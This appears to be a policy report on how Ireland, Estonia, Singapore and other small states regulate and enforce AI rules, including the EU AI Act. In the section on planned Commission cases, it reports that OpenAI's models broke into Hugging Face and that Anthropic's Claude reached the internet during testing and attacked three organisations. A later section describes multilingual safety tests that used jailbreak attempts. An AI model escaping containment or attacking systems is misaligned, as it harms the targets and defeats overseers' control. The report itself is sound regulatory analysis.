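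Two of the eleven regulators couldn't use the adjudicators at first. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Irish Act into force on 31 July, except for two entries on that list. In the bill, which parliament left unchanged, those entries are Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission (DPC), the two listed regulators that deal most with large online platforms. The reason for the exception may be administrative, but the two can't seek fines through this procedure until a later order brings them in.

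The AI Office of Ireland is the country's contact point for the Commission. It keeps a register of banned practices and serious incidents, runs a forum for the regulators and gives them access to experts. None of its listed functions lets it order a regulator to open a case.

The AI Office of Ireland's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). He had spent much of his career in health and utility regulation. By contrast, the government's pick for the DPC a year earlier was a former Meta lobbyist.

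### A complaint about emotion-reading software

A hypothetical call centre in Cork has 200 employees and an annual turnover of €40 million. It installs software that listens to staff and scores their mood. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so an employee complains.

She can write to the AI Office of Ireland or to a regulator, probably the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. Whoever receives the complaint first assesses it, and can then dismiss it if it is trivial, transfer it to another authority or refer it to the EU AI Office.

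If the Workplace Relations Commission takes the case, its officers can enter the call centre, seize equipment and search its data systems. They can also acquire a sample of the software under a false identity. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to five years in prison.

The officers can order the company to stop using the software immediately. The company has seven working days to appeal to the District Court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. That protects employees during the case, though a well-funded company can sometimes win a suspension, as TikTok did with the DPC's orders.

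Fining a company takes longer because the officers must first send it a notice that sets out their suspicions and evidence, and let it reply. The Workplace Relations Commission can publish this notice, which could embarrass the company well before anyone has proved a breach. If the officers still suspect a breach, they can refer the case to the AI Office of Ireland with the commission's consent. The office then assigns an adjudicator, normally the next on its register, so neither side can choose a sympathetic one.

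The company has at least 30 days to make its case in writing. The adjudicator holds a hearing only if they can't establish the facts from written evidence. They then decide whether a breach more likely than not occurred. If so, they ask both sides what the fine should be.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. The call centre would therefore owe at most 7 percent of €40 million, or €2.8 million. A public body that used the same software would owe at most €1 million.

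Next, the Workplace Relations Commission has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It can drop the case if it isn't satisfied that there was a breach, but it can't increase the fine. The company then has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it doesn't appeal, the commission must ask the court to confirm the decision. The court must confirm it unless it finds a fundamental error of law or an excessive fine, which it can reduce. Any fine goes to the Irish treasury.

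The fixed periods after referral add up to about three months. The investigation, the adjudicator's deliberations and the court case could add much more. The adjudicator can also refer a disputed point of law to the High Court and must wait for the answer. But a company that loses in the High Court can go to the Court of Appeal only with the High Court's permission, and only on a point of law of exceptional public importance.

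As in data protection, a company pays nothing until a court has confirmed the fine, so a large company still has a reason to appeal. Other European regulators repeatedly forced the DPC to toughen its data protection decisions. Under the EU AI Act, however, they can't raise Irish fines if Irish regulators propose low ones again, though they can act against the same product in their own countries.

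### How much influence does the enterprise minister have?

The Irish Act says the AI Office of Ireland is independent. It also makes the minister for enterprise, tourism and employment, whose department promotes foreign investment, responsible for much of the office's structure.

The minister chose the first board of the AI Office of Ireland. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) lists seven members. One, Michelle Kearney, works in the minister's department and led the work to set up the office. Another is a director of Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that helps Irish companies export. The chair is a retired senior civil servant, two members are professors, and two hold senior AI or data jobs in business. The biographies mention nobody who works for a trade union or consumer group.

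The minister will probably have less direct control over later appointments. The Public Appointments Service will recommend new board members, and the board will choose future chief executives, though it will still need the minister's consent.

The minister can also give the AI Office of Ireland written orders to follow government policy on AI, and has to put each order before parliament. This power mostly covers promoting AI, informing the public and advising the government. It doesn't cover adjudication and fines, the coordination of regulators, or regulators' access to experts, so the minister couldn't lawfully use it to stop a case against Google.

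Control over staffing gives ministers a less visible way to influence enforcement. The AI Office of Ireland needs the approval of two ministers, including the enterprise minister, to appoint staff. A minister who wanted weak enforcement could keep the office small without intervening in any case. Outsiders would also struggle to find out how the office handled individual cases, because freedom of information law covers only records about its general administration.

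As one of the 15 authorities, the enterprise minister has to enforce the rules on some AI products while trying to attract the companies that make such products. IDA Ireland, the state's agency for attracting foreign investment, explains the enforcement system to companies in *What the EU AI Act means for companies operating in Ireland*. Telling investors what the law is isn't improper, but it shows how closely Ireland connects regulation with its appeal to business.

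Niamh Smyth, the minister whose title covers both trade promotion and AI, said the Irish Act strengthens the country's position as a "digital regulatory hub". The AI Office of Ireland is also officially tasked with driving AI innovation and adoption, which gives it a double role much like that of Singapore's IMDA.

Dependence is a less convincing explanation for that double role when Ireland is compared with Spain. Spain doesn't rely on a few American technology groups for its tax revenue, yet its AI supervision agency, the first in the EU, also supports innovation. Governments may combine the two jobs because the EU AI Act aims both to promote AI and to make it safe.

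### One regulator or fifteen?

Existing regulators know the businesses they supervise. The Health Products Regulatory Authority already checks medical devices, so it's better placed than a general AI agency to judge software that reads scans. Companies also don't have to deal with two regulators for one product.

Spreading enforcement across many regulators could also weaken the effects of dependence. A technology company that wanted lenient treatment everywhere would have to win over all of them, and most have little to do with its taxes or jobs. The railway regulator, for example, has no obvious reason to fear that Microsoft will leave Dublin. A single AI regulator would be easier to influence, particularly if it reported to the enterprise minister.

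Each regulator may expect another to act. If a start-up's companion chatbot gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice, the media, consumer and data protection regulators might each have a reason to leave the case to someone else. The AI Office of Ireland can bring them together, but it can't make any of them take the case. Israel's coordination centre has a similar weakness, although Irish regulators at least have a binding AI law to enforce.

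Staffing is also a problem. The EU AI Act requires every member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff who understand AI, data and cybersecurity. Hiring these experts separately for 15 authorities would be expensive, and many would earn more at the companies they regulate. Sharing experts through the AI Office of Ireland should help if the office has enough of them. In August, the European Commission warned that effective enforcement would depend partly on adequate resources for national authorities.

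Using existing regulators seems sensible for banks, hospitals and railways, where supervision was already strong, but less so for general consumer products. The government could fill much of this gap by letting the AI Office of Ireland handle cases that no other regulator covers. Matheson reports that the minister planned to make the office a market surveillance authority through a separate order. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) added further authorities. If the office gets market surveillance powers, how it uses them will matter more than its work as a coordinator.

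### What the Commission supervises

The Digital Omnibus on AI extended the EU AI Office's supervision beyond general-purpose models to two main groups of products. One is AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The other is AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with more than 45 million users a month in the EU.

| Example | Who supervises it | What Irish bodies can do |
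|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot | EU AI Office | Pass on complaints |
| A chatbot that a company builds on its own model | EU AI Office, since the Omnibus | Pass on complaints |
| An AI feature inside Facebook | EU AI Office, since the Omnibus | Pass on complaints |
| A hiring tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authorities | Investigate and seek a fine |
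| A bank's credit-scoring software | National authorities | Act through the Central Bank |
| Personal data that a company uses to train a model | Data protection regulators | Lead the case if the company has its main EU base in Ireland |

The transfer covers much of what Google and Meta offer to consumers, including Google's chatbot and the AI features on Meta's platforms. Microsoft, by contrast, sells products that run on OpenAI's models. Because different companies make the model and the product, these products would stay with national authorities unless they are part of a very large platform such as LinkedIn. Microsoft is also one of Ireland's three largest taxpayers, so these products would be a good test of whether dependence makes Irish regulators lenient.

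Even there, leniency from Irish regulators would protect the company only in Ireland, a market of about five million people, because regulators elsewhere could still act against the same product.

Enforcement can still depend on Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) where AI and personal data overlap. If Grok broke the EU's new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, the EU AI Office would enforce the ban, because Grok runs on its developer's own model and is part of a very large platform. But the DPC is already investigating Grok's sexualised images under data protection law, where it is the lead authority. The two regulators could therefore act years apart.

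The transfer also makes the Commission the target of lobbying by governments. The Commission has less to fear if a company leaves Ireland, because it doesn't lose the corporation tax. But Ireland can argue a company's case in Brussels, and the Commission may worry about how Washington will react to fines on American companies.

### The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big cases will probably concern severe risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

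The Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August with requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Among other questions, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments that the models can't break out of.

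Formal investigations could start in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both companies serve European users through subsidiaries in Dublin. Having their main EU base there would normally make the DPC their lead data protection authority, but under the EU AI Act it gives Irish bodies no say in whether the Commission investigates them or how much it fines them. The DPC might still have a case of its own if the agents took Europeans' personal data.

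These investigations would show whether the Commission can act firmly against companies based in Ireland. They would be weaker evidence of what Ireland would have done in the Commission's place, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the country's three largest taxpayers. A case against Google or Microsoft would be better evidence of that.

The Commission may also be short of staff. Before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The DPC, which has struggled with its own caseload, had more than twice as many staff.

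The law may be a bigger obstacle. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers this. If those lawyers are right, the Commission can't fine either company for the incidents under the Act, and no Irish authority has the power to do it instead.

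## What has Estonia wanted from EU AI rules, and how does Ireland compare?

Estonia and Ireland wanted many of the same things from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Both asked for fixed new dates for the high-risk rules, and both thought the draft moved too much supervision to the EU AI Office. But Estonia wanted national regulators to keep national cases, while Ireland, which hosts many very large platforms, wanted a platform's host country to have the first chance to act.

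Ireland's request fits its dependence on a few foreign companies. Estonia's requests are harder to explain as protection for its start-ups, because Estonia wanted companies to keep a duty that the draft would have lifted. Almost all the requests concern ordinary harms from AI products. Neither state asked for lighter duties on developers of the most advanced models.

### Estonia's government as a user of AI

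Estonia was debating AI law as early as 2017, when officials began to consider giving AI systems their own legal status, between that of a company and that of property. People called the idea the "kratt law", after a creature from Estonian folklore that does its master's chores. In 2019, a government expert group concluded that no such status was needed, because AI acts on behalf of people and organisations, who remain responsible for it.

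Since then, the government has mostly tried to get people to use AI. Its first national strategy covered 2019 to 2021. The announcements Ku cites include AI Leap, a 2025 programme for schools, and Eesti.ai, which the government launched with leading entrepreneurs in January 2026 to double productivity. State agencies also use AI, for example to check from satellite images whether farmers have mown subsidised grassland.

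The Estonian state therefore has to obey the EU AI Act as well as enforce it. An agency that used AI to decide who qualifies for benefits would be running a high-risk system, as would a bank that used AI to score borrowers. Delaying the high-risk rules helps such agencies as well as start-ups.

### The government's position of February 2026

The Estonian government approved its position on the EU's digital simplification plans on 12 February 2026. Riigikantselei's letter informing parliament, *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026), treats the delay to the high-risk rules as the most urgent matter. The government wanted to give the Commission more time to write standards and guidance, and then give companies and public bodies enough time to adapt. It preferred fixed dates because everyone could plan around them.

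Some of Estonia's other requests would help young companies. The EU AI Act eases several duties for small and medium-sized firms, and Estonia supported extending this relief to somewhat larger ones. It also wanted room to test AI in real conditions without too many EU rules.

The government was also thinking about its own work. It insisted that public bodies, too, be able to train AI when they need to, and that simplification not weaken cybersecurity. It wanted data protection regulators to be free to set aside complaints that aren't a priority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which has a long backlog, would probably welcome that as well. Estonia also offered to host a planned EU system for reporting cyber incidents at the Estonian headquarters of eu-LISA, an EU agency that runs large IT systems.

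Riigikantselei also lists several things that Estonia refused to simplify. Estonia opposed a plan to limit people's right to see the data that organisations hold on them. It also wanted anyone affected by an important automated decision to keep the right to speak to a person and contest the decision. Estonia would have had little reason to defend either right if it had only wanted to spare its software companies trouble.

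### What each state asked for

Two weeks later, governments commented on the second compromise text, a revised draft by the country then chairing the Council of the EU. The Council's collection of these comments, dated 5 March 2026, contains replies from 21 of the 27 member states. Officials wrote the comments for one another and the Council restricted their circulation, so they are probably franker than a press release. But they come from only one stage of a negotiation, and Estonia described its comments as initial thoughts that its parliament had yet to approve.

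| Issue | Draft text | Estonia | Ireland | Another member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 | Support, with standards ready beforehand | Support | Austria: keep the old dates and delay only the penalties |
| Training staff in AI | Governments encourage companies to do it | Companies keep the duty | Asks for guidance | Slovenia: companies keep the duty |
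| Systems exempted from the high-risk rules | Companies register them with fewer details | Could drop registration if other safeguards exist | Keep registration and list the countries of use | Sweden: no registration |
| AI inside very large platforms | EU AI Office alone supervises it | EU AI Office takes cross-border cases, and national powers remain | Host country acts first | Germany: supports the EU AI Office |
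| Fines | Governments consider the interests of smaller firms | Remove this as unnecessary | No comment | Belgium: keep it for small and medium-sized firms only |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent | No ban yet | No comment | Supports a ban | Spain: a ban is a "red line" |
| Naming national supervisors | No extra time | No comment | Consider more time | Germany: made the suggestion |

### Who should train staff?

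The original EU AI Act requires every company that makes or uses AI to ensure its staff understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a requirement that it and governments encourage training. Companies with high-risk systems would still have separate training duties.

Suppose a shop in Tartu uses a chatbot to answer customers. The original rule requires the owner to make sure employees know the chatbot can invent a returns policy. Under the draft, the government might offer a course, but the owner wouldn't have to use it.

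Estonia objected that companies "also have their part in raising AI literacy levels". It rewrote the sentence so that companies would keep the duty and governments would help them, especially smaller ones. It also suggested that the EU's online academy produce training materials. Its main argument was that a country whose workers understand AI will be more competitive.

This counts against the expectation that a state with a young software sector will want light duties for start-ups. A five-person company would surely prefer a free course to a legal duty. But the request suits a small administration, which would struggle to train workers in every industry. It might also suit companies that sell AI, because trained customers misuse AI less.

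Slovenia also wanted to keep the duty, but its aim was for employees to use AI responsibly and know its limits and possible effects on human rights. Slovenia is a small state that mostly exports manufactured goods such as medicines and cars, so a state can take this position without depending on software. Poland also thought it was wrong to rely only on encouragement, although it mainly wanted the Commission to provide more money and materials. Ireland took no side and asked what the change would mean for governments and regulators.

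### Products that claim an exemption

The EU AI Act lets a company decide that its product isn't high-risk even if it's used in a sensitive area such as hiring. A tool that only converts CVs into one format might qualify, because it does a narrow task and doesn't evaluate applicants. The company has to write down its reasoning and register the product in an EU database.

The Commission proposed to drop the registration. The compromise text restored it but left out the company's reasons and the countries where it sells the product. Ireland welcomed the return of registration and wanted the list of countries restored too. Without that list, an Irish regulator could find a doubtful product in the database and not know whether anyone in Ireland was using it.

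Estonia agreed in principle with dropping registration, but it worried that companies would claim the exemption to escape the high-risk rules. It suggested a short entry describing the product and its use. That would be less work for a start-up than the original form, and regulators would still know the product existed.

Sweden and France asked for much more relief. Sweden wanted to abolish both the registration and the written assessment, and France argued that paperwork for low-risk products would stifle innovation. Ireland and Estonia, despite their tech sectors, were closer to Germany and Italy, which wanted to keep the database useful for inspectors.

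Developers can use sensitive personal data, such as records of ethnicity or health, to check whether a system discriminates. The draft made an exception for this use only where strictly necessary. Sweden wanted a looser test. Ireland asked for examples of when the exception would apply to products that aren't high-risk. Estonia's February position accepted the exception only with good privacy protection.

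### Who should supervise the largest platforms?

Estonia's and Ireland's interests differ most clearly over the EU AI Office. The draft gave the office exclusive power over AI inside very large online platforms and over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Estonia accepted a central supervisor for problems that a single country can't handle. In its February position, it wanted to limit the EU AI Office to cross-border and systemic risks, and in its comments to the Council, it called exclusive power for the office "legally questionable". It proposed that the office act in cases with cross-border aspects and that national regulators keep their powers over AI on very large platforms.

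Ireland instead proposed that the EU AI Office act against AI on a very large platform only if the regulator in the platform's host country had not already acted on the same breach.

A social network with its European base in Dublin might add a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice, and a parent in Tallinn might complain.

| Proposal | Who would handle the case |
|---|---|
| The draft | The EU AI Office alone |
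| Estonia's | The EU AI Office, because the problem crosses borders, though an Estonian regulator could also act |
| Ireland's | An Irish regulator first, and the EU AI Office if the Irish regulator did nothing |

Ireland's version would have restored much of the role it has under data protection law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already divides supervision between the Commission and host countries, and Ireland said the EU should find out whether that works before giving the Commission more power. It also warned that the draft would "undermine the country-of-origin principle", under which a company answers mainly to the regulator where it is based.

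But Ireland's wording went further than the law it cited. Under the Digital Services Act, a host country can enforce the shared duties against a very large platform only if the Commission hasn't already opened a case about the same breach. Ireland wanted to reverse that order for AI, so a wish for consistency between the two laws doesn't explain its position.

Fear of losing investment might explain Ireland's amendment, but a government that dreaded a quarrel with Google could have been glad to let the Commission impose the fines and take the blame. Any of three motives would lead to the same amendment. Ireland may have thought that its own regulators would be more understanding. It may also have wanted to keep something it can offer investors, since a company based in Dublin would rather deal with one regulator that it knows. Or Irish regulators may simply have wanted to keep their work.

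Many governments that don't host American platforms disliked the draft. The Netherlands feared that EU officials would inspect police forces and courts that used AI. Poland worried about access to public bodies' data and warned that companies could put a model and a product into separate legal entities to escape the EU AI Office. Resistance to central supervision is therefore weak evidence of dependence. Ireland's proposal that the host country go first is better evidence, because none of the other 20 governments that commented asked for this. Luxembourg, where Amazon has its European base, would have been a useful comparison, but it didn't comment.

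The final law put AI on very large platforms under the EU AI Office, against Ireland's wishes. Ireland might have had a better chance with allies. In TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), a magazine article from an Estonian technical university, the researcher Aleksi Kajander argues that small states have more influence when they make joint proposals. But Estonia and Ireland would have struggled to write one on this issue, because an Estonian regulator would gain little from taking power away from Brussels if Ireland's regulator then had priority.

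### Time for regulators and companies

Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty. Estonia agreed, and added that standards and guidance had to be ready before the new deadlines. Germany, Denmark and Sweden also wanted fixed dates, so this request is weak evidence of how dependence on a national tech sector shapes a state's position.

Austria wanted a stricter approach, in which the high-risk rules would apply from the original date of August 2026 and only the penalties would be delayed. Companies would have had to start complying then, and regulators could have advised them and ordered them to fix dangerous products before the penalties took effect. Neither Ireland nor Estonia took up this option.

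Ireland also asked the others to consider a German suggestion to give governments more time to name their supervisors, or to protect governments from legal action by the Commission until they finished. Ireland had already named its authorities but had not yet passed the law giving them powers. The suggestion would have protected the Irish state from embarrassment but done little for Microsoft.

Many of the other Irish comments read like questions from regulators. Several came from ComReg, which regulates telecoms and radio equipment. Under the EU AI Act, a radio device containing AI can count as high-risk if it needs an outside check, but manufacturers can often avoid the check by following official standards. ComReg asked whether devices that avoid the check this way would still count as high-risk. It was asking partly about its own workload, since the answer affects how many products it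 has to supervise.

Ireland also wanted to know who would supervise a credit-scoring system built by the same company as its underlying model. It asked the EU AI Office to consult national regulators before opening an investigation, to avoid duplicate cases. That is sensible, but it would also give the host country early notice of a case against one of its large employers.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

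Spain proposed banning AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, after users of the chatbot Grok made many such images. Ireland supported the ban. It also wanted the ban to cover child sexual abuse material and to be drafted carefully to avoid unintended effects. X, which offers Grok, has its European base in Dublin, so Ireland was backing a new rule against a company it hosts.

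This is some evidence against the idea that Ireland protects every technology company. But X isn't one of Ireland's three largest taxpayers, and any government would find it very hard to oppose such a ban in public. We would also expect this result if Culpepper is right that business loses power when voters are paying attention. Estonia didn't mention the ban in its comments, but that doesn't mean it was opposed. Finland had doubts because it feared that a new ban would slow approval of the delay that companies were waiting for.

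Both states were silent on another rule about AI-made content. The draft gave companies with existing image, audio and text generators six more months to add hidden marks that let software recognise their output. Poland and Greece wanted to remove the extra time. Poland called it a "red line", arguing that fact-checkers and platforms needed the marks quickly because of elections. But 15 of the 21 governments made no comment, so the Irish and Estonian silence is weak evidence that either state was favouring AI companies.

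### Start-ups, multinationals or small administrations?

Estonia's requests reflect the interests of a small administration more than those of start-ups. It wanted companies to do their own training, and it wanted to keep national supervision where it has the capacity. In the wider digital package, it also asked the EU to consider how new duties to publish data would affect smaller member states.

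Estonia did give start-ups some support, mainly through the delay and the relief for growing companies. But it also wanted to remove a sentence that requires governments to consider the interests of smaller firms when they set penalties, arguing that fines already have to be proportionate to a company's size. The change would have made little difference to start-ups, because a separate rule gives smaller firms a lower maximum fine and Estonia didn't try to change it. Still, a government that put start-ups first would probably have kept the sentence.

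Ireland's requests are more mixed. Its questions about registration, radio equipment and deadlines mostly reflect what its regulators need, and some of them would slightly burden companies. Only the amendment on very large platforms clearly follows from Ireland's role as a host to multinationals. That amendment deserves more weight than a dozen technical questions because it could have mattered most to those companies.

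France, which is neither small nor dependent on AI companies for its tax revenue, asked for more relief than Ireland or Estonia. It wanted to raise the EU's threshold for systemic risk in general-purpose models from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This request concerned severe risks, unlike nearly everything Ireland and Estonia asked for. France argued that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold was outdated and covered models with no proven systemic risk. The change would also probably have exempted the models of its leading developer, Mistral, which fall below the higher threshold. A government may push harder for a domestic AI company that it hopes will grow than for foreign companies that already provide it with tax revenue.

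## How do these states act in international AI governance?

The five states have joined many international statements on AI, but hardly any of these oblige a company to do anything. The only treaty among them, the Council of Europe's AI convention, has not yet entered into force. Singapore has done the most to shape research and testing abroad. Taiwan can't join most of the groups the others belong to.

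These states' technology companies have lost more from US chip export controls than from any AI safety agreement outside the EU. Taiwan and Singapore help enforce those controls, partly because they depend on the United States for customers, technology and, in Taiwan's case, protection.

### What each state has joined

In the table, "through the EU" means that the EU joined on behalf of its members and the state did not join separately.

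| Agreement or group | Legally binding? | Israel | Taiwan | Singapore | Ireland | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Yes, once in force | Signed, not ratified | No | No | Through the EU | Through the EU |
| International network of AI testing institutes (2024) | No | No | No | Founding member | Through the EU | Through the EU |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Through the EU |
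| Paris summit statement (2025) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group (2025) | No | Founding signatory | Takes part without signing | Founding signatory | Through the EU | Observer, and through the EU |

The focus of the three summit declarations has shifted away from safety. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), mentions safety alongside other priorities, such as jobs and energy use. The New Delhi text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary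 measures".

Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. A declaration that all four can accept is unlikely to burden software companies in small states such as Estonia.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted its AI convention to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention mainly addresses ordinary harms, such as discrimination by a system that a public body uses.

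Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. By October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe says the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from its member states. The EU isn't a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. Even if the last of them did so in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

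Ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention might not burden Israeli companies much. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it can choose how. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". Israel could perhaps take Ukraine's approach and rely on its existing sector regulators. The convention does not cover national defence, so it would not restrict the Israeli army.

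Singapore's absence from the signatories is weak evidence of its attitude to binding rules. Until the convention enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the countries that helped to negotiate it can sign, and Singapore wasn't one of the negotiators.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from the United States and China. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May, covers general-purpose AI and pays a good deal of attention to severe risks.

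The document divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. If a model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, researchers assessing risks would measure whether it makes the task easier than a search engine does. Those working on trustworthy systems would look for training methods that make the model refuse, even when a user disguises the request. Those working on control would look for ways to detect and stop misuse after release.

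The consensus also identifies work that rivals could share without giving up a commercial or military advantage. American and Chinese developers may want to keep their training methods secret, but both would benefit from better ways to check that a system stays under human control.

Governments do not have to fund this research, and developers do not have to use the results. Still, an agreed list of problems can help researchers who seldom meet, and Singapore was one of the few places that could easily invite both groups.

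### How the joint tests worked

Singapore was one of ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024. The network lets government testing bodies compare their methods. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The institutes ran three joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025. The first was a trial in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to learn whether different teams running similar tests would get comparable results. They looked at academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given.

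The second test, which Singapore helped lead, examined whether two open models behaved as safely in other languages as in English. The testers used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Suppose one prompt was a request for a private person's home address. A translator would put it into Malay, and the model would answer. A second AI model would rate whether the answer was acceptable, and a Malay speaker would check the rating. The human check matters because an answer might contain an apology for being unable to help but still give the address, and the second model might rate it acceptable based on the apology alone.

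The testers found that safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that automated judges still needed human checks. But small differences between languages may be due to chance. If the prompts were split evenly, there were about 120 for each type of harm in each language. For a model that answered 90 percent of those safely, the margin of error would be about five percentage points in either direction.

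The third test covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which are mostly ordinary harms, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks, which can be a severe risk. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because they take many steps. An agent that fails to steal a password may have refused, or it may have tried and made a mistake, so the testers had to read the record of its actions as well as check the outcome.

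These tests are useful to a small state because it can run them on open models without a developer's permission. They also place almost no burden on developers, because the network has no power to delay a release and a company with a closed model can decide how much access to give.

### A playbook for small states

Singapore also advises governments that have even less influence over AI. In 1992 it helped set up the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that now has 108 members. Singapore and Rwanda compiled the members' experience into IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024).

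The members said their main problems were a lack of money, small home markets, limited access to data and too few experts. They also feared that international discussions of AI rules would overlook their circumstances. The playbook gives examples of what other governments have done, and it covers training workers and getting companies to use AI as well as safety.

Estonia's economy ministry and its consumer protection regulator both contributed. The ministry wrote that small states often lack powerful computers and advanced research, and it wanted governments to build open-source tools that others could reuse. Its targets for 2030 include AI use by every public body and by 75 percent of the private sector.

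Slovakia's digital ministry was more open about the commercial motive, saying that helping countries agree on AI governance makes small states more visible and gives their businesses larger markets with compatible rules. This resembles the earlier argument that exporters benefit from rules their buyers recognise, although Slovakia depends more on making cars than on software.

### Can Singapore mediate between the US and China?

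Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some middle powers, which Tran calls "technological swing states", can use the rivalry between the United States and China to their advantage. These states have real technical ability and ties to both sides, but they can't force anyone to adopt their rules.

AI models are hard to understand. Even a developer that can see all of a model's internal numbers may not know why it gave a certain answer. Tools for explaining answers often produce a plausible story afterwards, and two tools can produce different stories about the same answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons for secrecy.

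If nobody can inspect a model fully, people have to base their trust on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's certificates. A third country with respected institutions could therefore gain influence by checking systems or translating one side's rules into terms the other accepts.

Tran describes three approaches. South Korea delays and hedges because its chipmakers need both American technology and Chinese customers. India tries to shift the discussion, for example towards development. Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with different powers on different subjects without fully joining either side. Tran thinks Singapore can do this with little difficulty because its strengths are in data, standards and digital services. It could change a partnership in these fields more easily than South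 Korea could move a chip factory.

The Singapore Consensus supports part of this theory, since Americans and Chinese met in Singapore and agreed on a text. Singapore has also kept some distance from Washington by signing the Paris statement, which China signed but the United States did not.

The joint tests support the theory less well. China isn't in the network, so Singapore has been helping the United States and its partners compare methods with each other. There is no sign that the United States or China relies on a Singaporean certificate to judge the other's models. AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, would be a poor basis for such a certificate because it has no pass mark.

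Some of Tran's evidence is also weak. Tran cites Singapore's leading role at the Bletchley summit and says that few other Southeast Asian states took part. But the British list of participants also includes Indonesia and the Philippines, and attending the summit does not show that a state led it.

Tran doesn't claim that Singapore planned this, or that a central position leads directly to influence. This caution is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any useful meeting in Singapore could count as mediation. So far, Singapore looks like a good host for talks between the two sides, but it hasn't become a judge that both trust.

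### Taiwan's limited access

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet it appears on none of the three summit lists. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, and China opposes its entry into international bodies. Its absence is therefore not evidence that Taiwan's government dislikes AI safety agreements or wants to protect its industry from them.

Some international groups include Taiwan. Digital Policy Alert lists it, as "Chinese Taipei," among the governments behind the Freedom Online Coalition's joint statement on *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). The list also includes Ireland and Estonia, which chaired the coalition that year, but not Israel or Singapore.

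Taiwan's relationship with the United States matters more. In December 2025, a Taiwanese reporter asked Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, whether Taiwan could become a full participant. Focus Taiwan reports that Helberg asked for "a little bit of room" for sensitive talks between the two sides. In January 2026, the two sides signed a joint statement endorsing Pax Silica's principles.

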